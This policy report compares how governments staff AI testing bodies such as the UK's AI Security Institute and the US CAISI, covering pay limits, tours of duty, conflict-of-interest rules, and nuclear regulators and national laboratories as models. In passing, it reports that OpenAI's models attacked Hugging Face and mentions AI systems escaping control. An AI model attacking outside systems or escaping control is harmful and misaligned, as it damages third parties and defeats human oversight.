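The commission also publishes the exceptions it approves, but only at pay band 2 (director level) and above. Most AISI researchers are probably below that, so the list is little help in counting those who joined this way. The commission doesn't say how many people were hired or how long each hire took, and it is reporting on the success of its own policy. Hiring by exception is also less fair, since a capable researcher whom AISI's staff have never heard of may not learn that a job exists. The commission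 describes exceptions as a way to get specialist skills for a fixed period, which suits short service, but a recruit who wants a permanent post would normally have to compete for one.

The standard hiring process at the AI Security Institute (AISI) is not especially quick. AISI's careers page, *Shape the UK's response to frontier AI*, describes a CV and short statement, one or two skills assessments, and two to four interviews. For technical jobs, AISI can hire people of almost any nationality and sponsor their visas, which gives it a much larger pool of candidates than if it hired only British citizens. Security clearance narrows the pool for the posts that require it. The two lower levels usually require at least two years of recent residence in the UK, and the highest usually requires ten. A researcher who moves from California can therefore start work at AISI but may wait years before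 seeing its most secret material.

### Who joined, and why

The AI Security Institute (AISI) began in 2023 as a government taskforce and grew quickly. The progress reports on its website describe leaders recruited from OpenAI by October 2023 and from DeepMind and Oxford by February 2024, along with 23 new researchers. By May 2024 the technical team had passed 30. Rosa Del Mar's *Uk Aisi Institutional Capacity And Operating Model* (2026), a newsletter's summary of an interview with AISI's then chief scientist, Geoffrey Irving, gives figures of roughly 100 technical experts and 200 total staff in March 2026. If these second-hand figures are right, the technical team grew by a net average of about three people a month from May 2024 to March 2026.

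Irving's account is the most useful evidence on motives because he left Google DeepMind to join AISI. In *Reflections on AISI*, which he wrote as he prepared to leave in 2026, he does not mention pay. He says his reasons for joining still hold: technical safety research is too slow, coordination among AI developers has too few resources, and governments have a large part to play in that coordination. As an example of his direct influence, he says officials asked him in his first few days to check the technical wording of the Seoul Commitments, a set of safety pledges that AI companies made in 2024.

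Irving expected to give up technical research for policy advice, and he now thinks he was wrong. He thinks safety teams inside AI firms pursue a fairly narrow range of strategies, which leaves an outside institute plenty to investigate. He concedes that work needing full access to a model's internals or very large training runs is still easiest at a firm. AISI therefore cannot offer researchers the deepest access to any one model, but it tests unreleased models from several developers, so they can compare competitors' models in a way that no employee of a single firm can. On its careers page, AISI also promises ample computing power, freedom from product pressure and the chance to publish.

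But the firms control part of that offer. City AM's *Anthropic researcher quits as colleague warns AI could 'kill all humans'* relays a Financial Times report from September 2026 that AISI did not get pre-release access to Claude Mythos 5.1, Anthropic's latest advanced model at the time. One missed model does not ruin the case for joining, but the government cannot guarantee access to a company's unreleased model, as it can a salary, unless a law compels the company to give it.

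These accounts also come from people who accepted the offer. Irving ends his article by inviting experienced researchers to apply for his job, and the careers page is an advertisement. Neither can show how many people turned AISI down, or how many never applied because of the salary.

### Turnover at AISI

AISI does not appear to publish an attrition rate, so the best evidence on turnover concerns its leaders. In December 2025 Adam Beaumont was director, Jade Leung was chief technology officer and Irving was chief scientist. A year later none of them held the same post. Irving left for family reasons, to move back to the San Francisco Bay Area and start a non-profit that will research AI alignment (how to make AI systems pursue the goals people intend). Leung gave up her full-time roles at the end of September 2026 for personal reasons, according to the Cabinet Office's *Dr Jade Leung appointed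 Vice-Chair of the AI Security Institute* (2026). By the end of November AISI had two directors, de Zoete and Burnikell, who signed the *Letter to Prime Minister Andy Burnham from AI Security Institute* (2026). The careers page also lists Yarin Gal, an academic, as a former research director.

Neither Irving nor Leung gave pay as a reason for leaving or announced a move to an AI firm. Both kept a connection to AISI, Irving as an adviser and Leung as vice-chair alongside a part-time fellowship at Stanford. This suggests that experts can remain useful to the government after a short period of service. But people seldom mention money when they announce a departure, and a few senior leaders may leave for different reasons than a 28-year-old engineer with an offer from OpenAI.

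In September 2026 the Financial Times reported that several AISI employees had gone on sick leave with stress, according to *Сотрудники ИИ-компаний жалуются на стресс из-за психологического давления* in the Russian newspaper Kommersant. The report attributed the stress to a heavy schedule of testing unreleased models and worry about how fast the technology was advancing, and it described low morale. A former employee told the Financial Times that believing you work on the world's most important problem can produce a stressful and sometimes toxic culture. This is a difficulty for the whole approach, because recruiting on the importance of the work attracts people who find it hard to stop.

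Managers at the AI Security Institute (AISI) do not treat mission as a substitute for pay. In 2026 they advertised for someone to lead work on pay, technical allowances and retention. *AISI Pay and Reward Lead* describes these as top priorities for the director and the chief technical officer. The job includes work on complex pay proposals for senior staff and "non-standard reward approaches". It pays £44,620, about £20,000 less than the lowest technical level, because it is an ordinary civil service post with no allowance. An institute that could rely on its mission would not need to make retention a priority, but the advertisement does not show whether people were already leaving over money or managers feared they soon would.

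The need to recruit is also growing. In October 2026 the government promised the AI Security Institute (AISI) another £120 million (The Straits Times, *Britain pledges more funding to guard against AI risks*), some of which will presumably pay for staff. That month AISI had eight notices on its jobs board, including a call for research directors.

### Tours of duty

In the United States, Michael Kratsios, director of the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy, has proposed the same idea for CAISI. He told a House committee in July 2026 that the government needed an organization that could recruit talented people for "tours of duty", limited periods of service before they return to other work. He accepted that such people could easily earn more in the private sector. But FedScoop's *CAISI would benefit from more resources, OSTP director tells lawmakers* quotes him as saying that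 the plan "does require resources". CAISI's budget was then $10 million a year.

A short tour reduces the total loss of pay, although the loss per year is the same. A software engineer who gives up the $500,000 median that Mahmood cites for the top of CAISI's range loses $304,800 a year before tax. That comes to about $610,000 over two years and about $1.2 million over the four years for which NIST can extend a CAISI appointment. The loss is larger if the engineer forfeits unvested shares by resigning. The engineer may recover some of it later if government experience makes them more valuable to employers.

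CAISI offers guest researcher arrangements and collaborations with non-profits as well as federal jobs, according to NIST's December 2025 notice *Express Interest in Working With CAISI*. Guest researchers normally stay on their own institution's payroll, so the federal salary ceiling does not limit their pay. AISI also takes people on secondment, which means their employer lends them for a fixed time.

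Secondment works less well in industry, where the experts work. *Building AI Surge Capacity*, a report by the Institute for Law & AI, examines how the US government could bring in outside specialists during an emergency. The routes it found most promising each have a serious limit.

| Route into US government | Advantage | Main limit |
|---|---|---|
| Assignment under the Intergovernmental Personnel Act | The home employer and the government can share the cost of the salary | For-profit companies cannot take part |
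| Expert or consultant appointment | Open to people from private firms | The appointee may not do work that regular staff already do |
| Schedule A appointment, a form of excepted service | A wider range of duties | No sharing of salary costs |

The first route suits a university researcher well, since the agency and the university can agree to maintain the researcher's full pay. It is not open to employees of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, who have much of the relevant expertise. They can use the other two routes, but they must either take the full pay cut or, as consultants, avoid duties that belong to permanent staff. In a unit whose permanent staff already test models, that restriction could prevent consultants from testing models, even if the agency wanted them for that work.

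### Emergency reserves

The institute separately argues for using temporary staff in a crisis. It says that keeping hundreds of specialists permanently at private-sector salaries would be prohibitively expensive, and that people working on the newest systems have the most current knowledge. It concludes that the government should be able to call on these people when an AI system is misused or escapes control.

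The present hiring routes are too slow for this. Even the expedited ones routinely take three to six months, the institute found. At that pace, if an agency had begun hiring an expert on the day in July 2026 when OpenAI disclosed that its models had attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, the expert would have started between October and the following January. A Secret-level security clearance typically takes several months, and access to the most sensitive intelligence takes from six months to more than a year. Only US citizens can obtain a clearance, and past drug use may rule out or discourage other candidates.

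The institute's most ambitious proposal is a national AI reserve corps. The government would vet and clear experts in advance, train them together, and call them up for short periods with pay and job protection similar to those of military reservists. They would serve as special government employees, a category for people an agency expects to employ for no more than 130 days in a year. The institute also suggests keeping experts on retainer through contracts, which avoids some hiring rules but raises questions about contractors' conflicts of interest.

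A reserve would remove the delay, because the slow steps would happen before the emergency, but it would not settle who could serve in a particular one. The institute acknowledges that firms may refuse to release people when they are most valuable. The people who best understand a failing model also usually work for the firm that built it. In the Hugging Face case they would have been employees of OpenAI, which had the most to lose from the findings. The reserve would be most useful when the model's developer is not under suspicion, or when experts from other firms know enough to investigate.

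### Lost continuity

Constant departures burden the staff who remain. If an agency has 100 technical staff who stay for two years on average, it must replace 50 of them every year. If each newcomer needs six months to become fully useful, about a quarter of the team is still learning at any time. With an average stay of four years, the agency replaces 25 people a year and about an eighth are learning. These numbers are illustrative, and a researcher who arrives from a frontier firm may need much less than six months. But some knowledge comes only with time in government, such as which official can act on a finding and how a particular firm responds to bad news.

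Tools can preserve some of what staff learn after they leave. AISI built and published Inspect, a software framework for testing models, so a new evaluator can rerun a predecessor's tests instead of designing new ones. About half of AISI's staff are not technical experts, and if they stay longer than the researchers, they can preserve its relationships with ministers and companies. Irving writes that success earned AISI more freedom to do things differently within government. New leaders inherit that freedom but could lose it.

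Short service is riskier for an agency with a licensing role. An AI evaluator who leaves after two years has probably finished several studies, since new models appear every few months. An NRC engineer may need longer than that to finish reviewing a single reactor application, and inspectors gain much of their skill from years of watching the same kinds of equipment. Tours of duty might bring a nuclear regulator a specialist in a new reactor design, but would be unlikely to meet its need for inspectors.

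### Shares, former employers and future ones

A researcher who joins the government from an AI firm for two years may own shares in the firm, have friends there or want to go back. Any of these could influence a test result, or give outsiders reason to suspect that it had. Conflict-of-interest rules rely mainly on disclosure, followed by recusal, which means staying out of any decision in which the person has an interest.

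Section 208 of title 18 of the US Code makes it a crime for federal employees to take part personally and substantially in a particular matter that affects their own finances or those of a spouse or minor child. A regulation exempts small holdings, up to $15,000 in matters involving specific companies, but it covers company shares only if they are publicly traded. A CAISI scientist who owns part of an unlisted AI firm must therefore sell the stake, obtain a waiver, or stay out of work that affects the firm's value. The agency learns of such holdings from its staff's confidential financial reports.

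The Office of Government Ethics can issue a certificate of divestiture, which lets an employee who sells shares to remove a conflict of interest postpone capital gains tax by reinvesting in Treasury securities or diversified funds. On a gain of $1 million, that could postpone up to $238,000 in federal tax. But the certificate does not make up for the growth a seller gives up, and special government employees cannot get one. A reservist who serves for eight weeks would have to sell without postponing the tax or accept a narrower job, and the Institute for Law & AI concludes that short appointments make divestment unappealing.

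Recruits who sell their shares still face restrictions. Under the federal ethics regulations, employees should normally stay out of a matter if an employer from the past year is a party to it and a reasonable person would question their impartiality, unless the agency authorizes them to take part. If CAISI spent equal time on the models of four firms, a recruit from one of them could be kept off a quarter of the work for the first year. A large team could tolerate that, but in a small team the recruit may be the only person who understands that firm's methods, and managers will feel pressure to grant the authorization.

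The rules on future employers are weaker. Section 208 also covers any organization with which an employee is negotiating for a job, so an evaluator who opens talks with a firm must stop testing its models, but it does not cover an evaluator who only hopes for an offer next year. After the evaluator leaves, section 207 permanently forbids representing the new employer before the government on a specific matter that the evaluator worked on personally and substantially. It does not forbid taking the job or advising the firm privately on how the government runs its tests. The Institute for Law & AI worries that post-service restrictions could interfere with an expert's career long after a brief appointment. These restrictions can last a lifetime, but they are narrow and may hardly affect a researcher who plans to write code rather than lobby.

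British conflict-of-interest rules rely more on employment terms than on criminal law. The Civil Service Management Code requires staff to declare shares and other business interests that they could advance through their official position, and to follow their department's instructions on whether to keep or sell them. The Business Appointment Rules require many former officials to seek approval before taking an outside job, normally for two years after a senior post and one year after others. The government can impose a waiting period or a temporary ban on lobbying. Enforcement depends largely on former officials caring about their reputation. A long compulsory wait would undermine the promise that experts can serve briefly and return to industry.

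An evaluator who tests unreleased models from three competitors and then joins one of them will still have some idea of the other two's weaknesses, whatever the recusal rules. Confidentiality duties forbid disclosure but are hard to enforce when the knowledge influences a research decision rather than appearing in a document. If firms come to fear this, they may give the government less access, and access is one of the main things that attracts recruits. An agency that depends on tours of duty therefore has a strong interest in strict exit rules, even though they make the tours less attractive.

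### Who can afford the pay cut

The financial sacrifice varies widely among experts. For many university researchers, AISI's upper pay levels would probably be a rise. Young researchers without children or a mortgage may accept £65,000 for two years in exchange for good mentors and a subject they care about, and Irving recommends AISI to people early in their careers partly for those reasons. A mid-career researcher with a family in London or San Francisco gives up more and cannot easily recover it.

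Recruitment by mission could therefore leave an agency with many junior staff and academics but few people who have recently trained a frontier model. AISI's early hires from OpenAI and DeepMind show that it can attract some of these people. Those most able to accept a low salary for a short period have already made a fortune from an AI firm's shares. But these shares often create a conflict of interest, and the people who hold the most also have the most to sell before they can test that firm's models.

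## The case for a separate agency with its own pay scale

Special pay authorities and tours of duty make exceptions for some of an expert unit's staff but leave the unit on its ministry's ordinary pay scale. A government could instead make the unit a separate employer that sets the salaries of all its staff, as several US financial regulators do.

Supporters of a separate agency argue that pay exceptions inside a ministry stay small and are easy to end. H.R. 9363 would cover only 15 people at CAISI for five years, and the NRC's special pay powers will lapse in the 2030s. An engineer who joins on the ordinary scale cannot count on moving to a higher one ten years later. A separate employer could raise its whole scale at once, which would also prevent much of the resentment that special rates cause.

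### Independence without control over pay

An agency can make its own regulatory decisions and still have little control over salaries. The NRC is independent and recovers most of its budget through fees, but Congress decides how much it may spend and how much it may pay any one person.

A separate body controls its own pay only if a law exempts it from government-wide limits, no ministry has to approve its salaries, and it has the income to pay them. The table compares the two American bodies with the British and French nuclear regulators.

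| Body | Legal form | Main limits on pay | Main source of money |
|---|---|---|---|
| NRC | Independent federal agency | General Schedule rates and legal ceilings, with ADVANCE Act exceptions | Fees on industry, within a budget that Congress sets |
| CAISI | Unit of NIST, a Commerce Department agency | NIST pay bands and their ceiling | Money from Congress |
| Office for Nuclear Regulation (UK) | Public corporation | Some fiscal controls and a budget that ministers oversee | Charges to industry |
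| Nuclear Safety and Radiation Protection Authority (France) | Independent administrative authority | Civil service rules, collective agreements and limits on posts | State budget |

### Britain's Office for Nuclear Regulation

The Office for Nuclear Regulation (ONR) licenses and inspects Britain's nuclear sites. The Energy Act 2013 created it as a separate body to replace a division of the Health and Safety Executive, the general workplace safety regulator. The ONR's *Framework document* (2018), an agreement with the Department for Work and Pensions, says that the Office for National Statistics classifies the ONR as a public corporation, a publicly owned body that operates at arm's length from ministers, so the standard Cabinet Office controls do not apply to it. Some government fiscal controls do, and the ONR has to work out which, with the department's help if it asks.

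The ONR's exemption from Cabinet Office controls mostly covers spending on things such as consultants, property and technology, so it does not allow the ONR to pay whatever it likes. The Secretary of State approves the resources within which the board must work, and the department reviews performance every quarter. According to the ONR, the department also approves some of its plans and financial commitments, including borrowing. None of these powers includes setting an inspector's salary, so the ONR's managers probably have a good deal of freedom over individual pay, within a total that ministers can influence.

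The best evidence on whether this has helped comes from *Nuclear Regulatory Review 2025* (Fingleton, 2025), which the Prime Minister commissioned from the economist John Fingleton. He found that some regulators paid too little to attract and keep enough qualified staff, which led to delays and overcautious decisions. He named the Environment Agency, the conservation agency Natural England, and the Ministry of Defence's Defence Nuclear Safety Regulator, but not the ONR.

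The Environment Agency and Natural England are both legally separate from their parent department, but the government's annual pay guidance normally covers bodies of their type. They have the same recruitment problem as the defence regulator, which is inside its ministry. This suggests that exemption from pay rules matters more than legal separation.

It is weak evidence, though. Fingleton gave the three bodies as examples, without salary figures. But a few months later, *Building our nuclear nation* (2026), the UK government's March response to the review, listed the ONR among the organizations that need better pay to attract and keep experts. It also said that pay for specialized regulatory jobs had not kept pace with the skill they require. The government was still collecting data on jobs and salaries, so it is unclear how far the ONR's pay had fallen behind or whether it was closer to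 industry pay than the other regulators' was.

Prospect, the union for professional staff at the nuclear regulators, also looks to the government for a solution. It responded to Fingleton's review by calling on the Chancellor, Britain's finance minister, to support the regulators in her Budget. In *Time to stop talking and start acting*, the union pointed out that several government-commissioned reports had already raised the problem of inadequate pay. A union has an interest in higher salaries, but Prospect's appeal to the Chancellor suggests that it does not expect the regulators to solve the problem alone.

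### Conditions on higher pay

Fingleton recommended giving regulators the flexibility to improve pay and conditions for technical jobs. The government accepted this and promised a plan by summer 2026, but it made the improvements depend on "substantial cultural change programmes" led by the regulators' own managers. It did not want salaries to rise while the problems identified in the review remained. Fingleton's main complaint was that both regulators and industry had become too averse to risk.

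The condition is reasonable from the taxpayer's point of view. If inspectors demand expensive changes that bring almost no safety benefit, paying them more will not make reactors cheaper or safer. But the condition also gives the government a way to influence a regulator that is supposed to make independent safety decisions. The ONR's managers now know that ministers will judge their culture before agreeing to better pay. In 2018 the chief nuclear inspector, not the chief executive, was responsible for licensing decisions. By the time of Fingleton's review one person held both jobs, so the official who needs the government's support on pay is also responsible for the decisions that ministers consider too cautious.

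Charging industry more could give the ONR greater control. The ONR recovers its costs from the companies it regulates, under a system the government considers inflexible. Ministers have promised to match fees more closely to inspectors' expertise and to let the ONR keep surpluses, within limits, to strengthen its capability. Some of these changes need legislation, and ministers also tied them to the culture program.

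Surpluses would help less with salaries than with one-time costs such as training. A £1 million surplus would give 100 inspectors a £10,000 raise for one year, before pension and tax costs. To keep paying it, the ONR would need another surplus every year or permanently higher fees. Funding raises from surpluses would also give the regulator an incentive to bill more hours, which is presumably one reason the government wants limits. Fingleton raised a similar concern about local councils. He supported letting some statutory bodies charge for their time so that they could afford better scientists, but he opposed extending this to councils because they and their consultants could profit from prolonging disagreements.

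### Moving more regulators into the ONR

Fingleton also proposed merging the defence regulator into the ONR, mainly because some sites answer to both regulators, which duplicates work, and because the defence regulator could draw on the ONR's specialists in fields such as reactor physics and seismic analysis. The government agreed and said it would deal with defence regulators' pay as part of the merger. The merger will test the argument for separation fairly directly, because the staff will move from a ministry to a public corporation while doing largely the same work. If their pay and recruitment improve, the change of employer will be a plausible cause, although the government may raise their pay at the same time for other reasons.

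The choice of parent department matters too. Many people told Fingleton it was odd for the Department for Work and Pensions to oversee the ONR, since it has no responsibility for nuclear policy. A department with no stake in nuclear power probably has little reason to argue with the Treasury for better-paid inspectors. The energy department would have more reason, but it promotes nuclear power, and some people feared the ONR would lose its independence there. Fingleton found no clear answer and made no recommendation.

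### The French merger

Until the end of 2024, France had two nuclear safety bodies. The Nuclear Safety Authority (ASN) regulated the industry, while the Institute for Radiation Protection and Nuclear Safety (IRSN) did research and gave expert assessments. A law of May 2024 merged the regulator with almost all of the institute to form the Nuclear Safety and Radiation Protection Authority (ASNR) on January 1, 2025. Like the old regulator, ASNR is an independent administrative authority, which acts in the name of the state but outside the control of ministers (ASNR, 2026).

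The technical institute, the IRSN, had freer employment rules than the regulator. According to a finance committee report from France's National Assembly, the IRSN was a public industrial and commercial establishment, a type of state body that operates mainly under private law. Its employees had private-law contracts and collective agreements. The regulator was more independent of ministers, but it employed civil servants and contract staff under public law.

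The merger left staff on different terms. A job notice from the new authority, ASNR, for a post assessing environmental radioactivity (*Chargé(e) d'évaluation des risques liés à la radioactivité de l'environnement*) describes a workforce of civil servants, public-law contract staff and private-law employees. Two people who review the same reactor may therefore be paid under different rules. In a body like this, resentment over pay can come from these inherited differences as well as from special rates for recruits.

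French legislators saw pay as part of the recruitment problem. A supporter of the merger bill told a committee of the Assemblée nationale that the bill would raise the pay of public-law contract staff in 2024 and improve their career progression, to make the jobs more attractive. The Assemblée's main report on the bill describes an article on higher pay at both the regulator and the institute, which also called for forecasts of the staff and money the new authority would need. Another article would let contract staff and private-law employees compete for permanent civil service posts in a competition closed to outsiders, which offers security rather than a higher salary.

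The regulator had been independent since 2006, but the government went to parliament to raise its staff's pay. Independence protected the regulator's judgments on reactors, while the state still controlled much of what it could offer employees. The institute's private-law contracts did not solve the problem either, because it still needed public money for raises.

Creating a new employer also takes time. In its first year the authority set up its budget and accounting systems, began to connect two sets of information systems, and adopted a single recruitment policy, according to the director general's review in ASNR (2026). On pay and conditions, it had only agreed on a timetable for renegotiating the collective agreements. A government that separates an AI testing unit from its ministry should expect a similar delay before recruits see much difference, although a small unit without existing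 collective agreements could move faster.

### How a budget controls an independent body

The state still controls the authority's budget and number of posts, as the dispute over its 2027 budget shows. In ASNR's *Avis n° 2026-AV-026* (2026), a formal opinion issued in May, its commissioners objected to cuts of about €30 million in an annual operating budget of €135 million, excluding salaries. They said that much of the saving would come from technical work, especially research, because support costs were already tight. The government also planned to remove 10 posts in 2027 and 2028 from a workforce of roughly 2,000, while a revival of the nuclear industry was adding to the work.

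The cut to operating money does not directly reduce salaries. The authority also could not use savings in that budget for raises, because French budget rules let managers move money out of the staff budget but not into it. A finance ministry can therefore hold down pay at an independent body without approving individual salaries.

Limits on the number of posts apply even to posts with outside funding. The commissioners asked for permission to hire up to five more postdoctoral researchers on temporary contracts, funded entirely by outside partners. They also wanted to restore six research posts lost in the merger.

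Their request on pay was even more modest. The authority's private-law employees have a profit-sharing scheme, a collective bonus linked to results, and the commissioners wanted to extend it to public-law staff. They thought equal conditions were important for building a single workforce. They asked for no extra money, but they still needed the state's agreement to make a change that an employer with full control over pay could have made itself.

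The French authority is more constrained than Britain's ONR because it depends on the state budget, while the ONR collects charges. But in both countries the government that granted independence kept enough control over money to slow or prevent a general pay rise. Separation is likely to bring higher pay only when the law that creates the body also exempts it from pay limits and gives it a reliable income. Finance ministries have good reasons to resist both, since a higher pay scale at one body encourages others to ask for the same.

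Separate bodies can also lose their status. The IRSN lasted from 2001 to 2024 before parliament merged it into the regulator, and the ONR's agreement with its parent department includes arrangements for closing it. Still, a government usually needs new legislation to abolish a statutory body, whereas a temporary pay authority ends unless someone renews it. Separation therefore protects staff for longer than a five-year exception does, even if it does not raise their salaries.

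### Proposals for CAISI

Nobody has yet set out a detailed plan for an independent CAISI with its own pay scale. The bill that Obernolte introduced in the U.S. House of Representatives keeps the center inside NIST. It allows but does not require the Secretary of Commerce to study two alternatives, which are moving the center to another agency of the Commerce Department and making it an agency of the department in its own right. The study would cover the advantages and disadvantages of each, and any extra powers and funding the center should have. If the Secretary did the study, he or she would have to send the results to the House and Senate committees within 30 days of finishing it.

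Either change would leave CAISI in the Commerce Department. NIST is already an agency of that department, and a new one would probably have the same pay ceiling unless Congress also exempted it, which the study could recommend. Without an exemption, CAISI would mainly gain a director closer to the Secretary and perhaps a clearer claim to its own budget. These gains would not raise salaries, but they could help recruitment because senior researchers may care about their influence over policy.

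In an America First Policy Institute brief, Mahmood and two colleagues put more weight on money and legal status. They report that CAISI has only 20 to 30 full-time employees, no basis in statute and no regular annual funding. It had received $30 million since its founding in 2024, compared with commitments of $36 million for Canada's institute, $39 million for Singapore's and more than $330 million for Britain's. They recommend that Congress establish CAISI in law and give it $50 million to $100 million a year, partly to protect its work from future administrations. That is also a reason to separate an agency from its ministry, but they do not recommend doing so.

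The brief proposes another exception to the usual pay rules. Congress would create a "Highly Qualified AI Experts" program, modelled on the Pentagon's power to hire a limited number of experts outside the federal hiring rules and pay them above the normal range. Agency heads or their chief AI officers could appoint up to 20 people this way. The brief also suggests using existing bonuses and critical position pay more widely.

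If the Commerce Department gave every place to CAISI, the 15 experts allowed under H.R. 9363 would make up half to three-quarters of the center's present staff of 20 to 30, and 20 experts could make up nearly all of it. The argument that these exceptions reach too few people becomes stronger if the center grows. With 100 technical staff, roughly the number at Britain's AISI, 15 experts would be fewer than one in six.

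Funding is probably a bigger obstacle than legal form. If an independent CAISI raised the salaries of 30 people from $197,200 to $290,000, the extra pay would cost about $2.8 million a year. That is 28 percent of its present $10 million budget, 14 percent of the $20 million a year that H.R. 9363 would authorize, and 3 to 6 percent of the budget that Mahmood recommends. CAISI also has to buy computing power to test models, so paying higher salaries from its present budget would mean running fewer tests. H.R. 9363 would only authorize the $20 million, and Congress would have to provide the money separately.

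CAISI also could not easily fund itself through fees. Nuclear companies pay their regulator because they cannot operate without a license. Under H.R. 9363, AI firms would submit their models through voluntary agreements, and the center would have no regulatory power, so a firm that disliked the fee could decline the test. Charging would be more practical if Congress made testing compulsory, though that would be a much larger change than a new pay scale.

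A small separate agency would also need its own people for payroll, contracts, legal advice and security, a cost that NIST can spread over thousands of staff. If six people in a 30-person agency did these jobs, a fifth of its staff would be doing no testing. The agency could buy these services from NIST or another department, as small federal agencies often do, but its hiring speed, which separation should improve, would then depend on a larger organization.

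AISI is the best evidence that an AI testing body can pay more without leaving its ministry. It is part of a government department, and its technical allowance lifts researchers' pay far above the base salary. But the allowance depends on continued support from officials and ministers. Congress could give CAISI a similar supplement, which would be quicker and cheaper than creating an agency at CAISI's present size. A separate agency would make more sense for a center with several hundred staff, a permanent legal mandate and a steady income.

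## The case for contracted laboratories

A government that cannot employ enough experts can pay a laboratory to do work such as modeling a reactor accident or testing a new fuel, and the laboratory can hire the specialists on its own terms. Supporters argue that an agency often needs an analysis rather than a permanent analyst, and that a laboratory with several customers can keep a rare specialist busy when no single agency could. The United States has done most of its nuclear weapons and energy research through contracted laboratories since the 1940s.

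### How a national laboratory employs its staff

Contractors run 16 of the Department of Energy's 17 national laboratories. The government owns the land, buildings and equipment, and a university, company or non-profit, or a partnership among them, manages the site under a management and operating contract. The contractor hires the scientists and sets their pay. The department reimburses the contractor's allowable costs and usually pays it a fee. When a new contractor takes over, most of the staff normally stay and move to its payroll.

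The Department of Energy's *DOE Management and Operating Contracts Guide* quotes the principles behind these contracts, which date from the Atomic Energy Commission. The contractor had to be an established industrial, business or academic organization with proven abilities. The commission remained legally responsible for the nuclear program, so it kept full access to information about the contractor's performance and the power to control the work as it found necessary. The model therefore always depended on the government having people who could use that power well.

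The Department of Energy controls laboratory pay mainly through what it agrees to reimburse. Before work starts, the department and the contractor negotiate an understanding on personnel costs. The department's *Acquisition Guide* (2019) says this should include the method for controlling pay increases and the employers used as benchmarks. A federal contracting officer then approves the contractor's plan for raises each year. Department guidance for 2025 treats compensation as reasonable if it is comparable to pay in the labor market where the contractor competes for staff. The main difference from the General Schedule is that a laboratory can ask for bigger raises when a competitor is paying more.

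Laboratory staff are not civil servants, so a federal hiring freeze does not directly cover them. Section 208, the criminal law on federal employees' financial interests, does not apply to them either, so the government relies on contract terms to deal with conflicts of interest.

### The limit on reimbursable pay

Congress limits how much of any contractor employee's compensation the government will reimburse. The limit began at $487,000, according to the White House's *Contractor Compensation Cap for Contracts Awarded on or after June 24, 2014* (2024), and rises each year with an official index of employers' labor costs. It reached $671,000 for 2025. The government had not published the 2026 figure by early January, so Shire and Buchanan (2026) applied the index and estimated $695,000 in *Government Contractor Compensation Cap for Calendar Year (CY) 2026*, an article for a consulting firm.

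A contractor may pay someone more than this limit, but it must cover the excess with its own money. An agency head can approve exceptions for scientists, engineers and other specialists whose skills the government needs. Under contracts older than the 2014 rule, the limit covered only senior executives, as the Department of Energy's *Acquisition Letter No. AL 2014-07* (2014) explains.

The highest basic salary for a federal senior scientist is $228,000, about a third of the contractor limit. This exaggerates the gap, because the limit also covers bonuses, deferred pay and some benefits. Federal benefits for the most educated staff cost roughly $72,000 a year. Including them raises the federal figure to about $300,000, and the contractor limit is 2.3 times that.

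Few laboratory scientists are likely to earn close to the limit, because the department must also find each person's pay reasonable, and a contracting officer must approve any pay package above a level set in the contract. The best available guide to ordinary pay is what research and development firms pay compared with the government, and those firms probably include some of the laboratories. The median nuclear engineer at these firms earns a salary 24 percent above the federal median, but only about 5 percent more in total compensation.

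The laboratories' advantage is greater for a few highly paid people. Neither the General Schedule nor the NRC's special pay authority can match the $240,000 that a fuel specialist can earn in industry, but a laboratory can offer that salary if it can show that the market requires it. The reimbursement limit even exceeds the $500,000 median that Mahmood cites for software engineers at AI companies, although a laboratory cannot offer them shares.

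### How the NRC buys expertise

The Energy Reorganization Act of 1974, which created the NRC, requires the energy department and other agencies to provide research services that the NRC requests, in return for payment. The NRC usually makes an agreement with the department, which has one of its laboratories do the work. NRC staff write a description of the work they want, the laboratory proposes people, a schedule and a cost, and an NRC employee monitors progress and reviews the results.

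The laboratories have also built many of the computer codes that the NRC uses to check applicants' calculations. Sandia developed MELCOR, which simulates severe reactor accidents. Oak Ridge maintains SCALE, which the NRC uses for calculations such as how well shielding blocks radiation and whether stored fuel could start a chain reaction. Idaho maintains SAPHIRE, which estimates the probabilities of different accident sequences. Each code needs a small group of specialists for decades, and the NRC would struggle to keep its own group busy all year.

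The NRC still has to make the regulatory decision, because federal policy reserves such decisions for government employees. A laboratory can calculate that a cooling system would fail at a certain temperature, but it cannot grant or refuse a license. Someone at the NRC has to understand the calculation well enough to rely on it and defend it at a hearing.

### Conflicts of interest

The energy laboratories also work for the department that promotes nuclear power, and some work for reactor developers. Engineers who helped a company choose its fuel may be the best qualified to review that fuel for the regulator, but their conflict of interest may also make them the least suitable.

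Section 170A of the Atomic Energy Act covers conflicts of interest in NRC contracts. Bidders must disclose relationships that could bias their work or give them an unfair advantage over competitors. The NRC may award the contract if it finds that a conflict is unlikely or that contract conditions would avoid it. Otherwise, it can proceed only if it decides that the contract is in the best interests of the United States and adds conditions to reduce the conflict. The NRC asks the energy laboratories for similar disclosures when it places work with them.

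These rules are practical when another qualified laboratory can take the job. That was hard to arrange for the proposed nuclear waste repository at Yucca Mountain in Nevada. The Nuclear Waste Policy Act of 1982 made the energy department the applicant and the NRC the licensing body. Several energy laboratories, including Sandia and Los Alamos, did scientific work for the department. If the NRC had relied on them too, the same institutions would have helped both prepare and review the application.

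In 1987 the NRC therefore sponsored the new Center for Nuclear Waste Regulatory Analyses at Southwest Research Institute, a non-profit contractor in San Antonio. It was a federally funded research and development center, a privately run organization with a long-term agreement to serve a government sponsor. Federal rules require such centers to be free of organizational conflicts of interest. The institute employed the geologists, hydrologists and materials scientists on its own terms, and they worked with NRC staff on a computer model of the repository, which the NRC could use to test the department's predictions. The department applied for a license in 2008, and NRC staff completed their safety evaluation in January 2015, by which time the government had stopped pursuing the project.

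The center shows that a regulator can buy independent expertise even when the usual laboratories have a conflict of interest. But its independence left it more reliant on a single customer. An energy laboratory can move staff to other work when a project ends, while a center that cannot work for the applicant has fewer other sources of work. The regulator then has to pay to keep the team together or risk losing it. Governments that want independent tests of AI models could face the same problem with non-profit evaluators, some of which rely on AI firms for income or access.

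### The cost of one expert-year

A laboratory costs more than its salaries, because the customer also pays for management, buildings, security and the contractor's fee. An agency has overhead too. According to the Congressional Research Service's *National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA) FY2027 Budget and Policy Issues*, the fiscal 2027 budget request includes $577.10 million for 1,992 full-time federal staff at the NNSA, the part of the energy department that maintains nuclear weapons. That is about $290,000 each for pay, benefits and related expenses, which gives a fair idea of the combined cost of staff and overhead.

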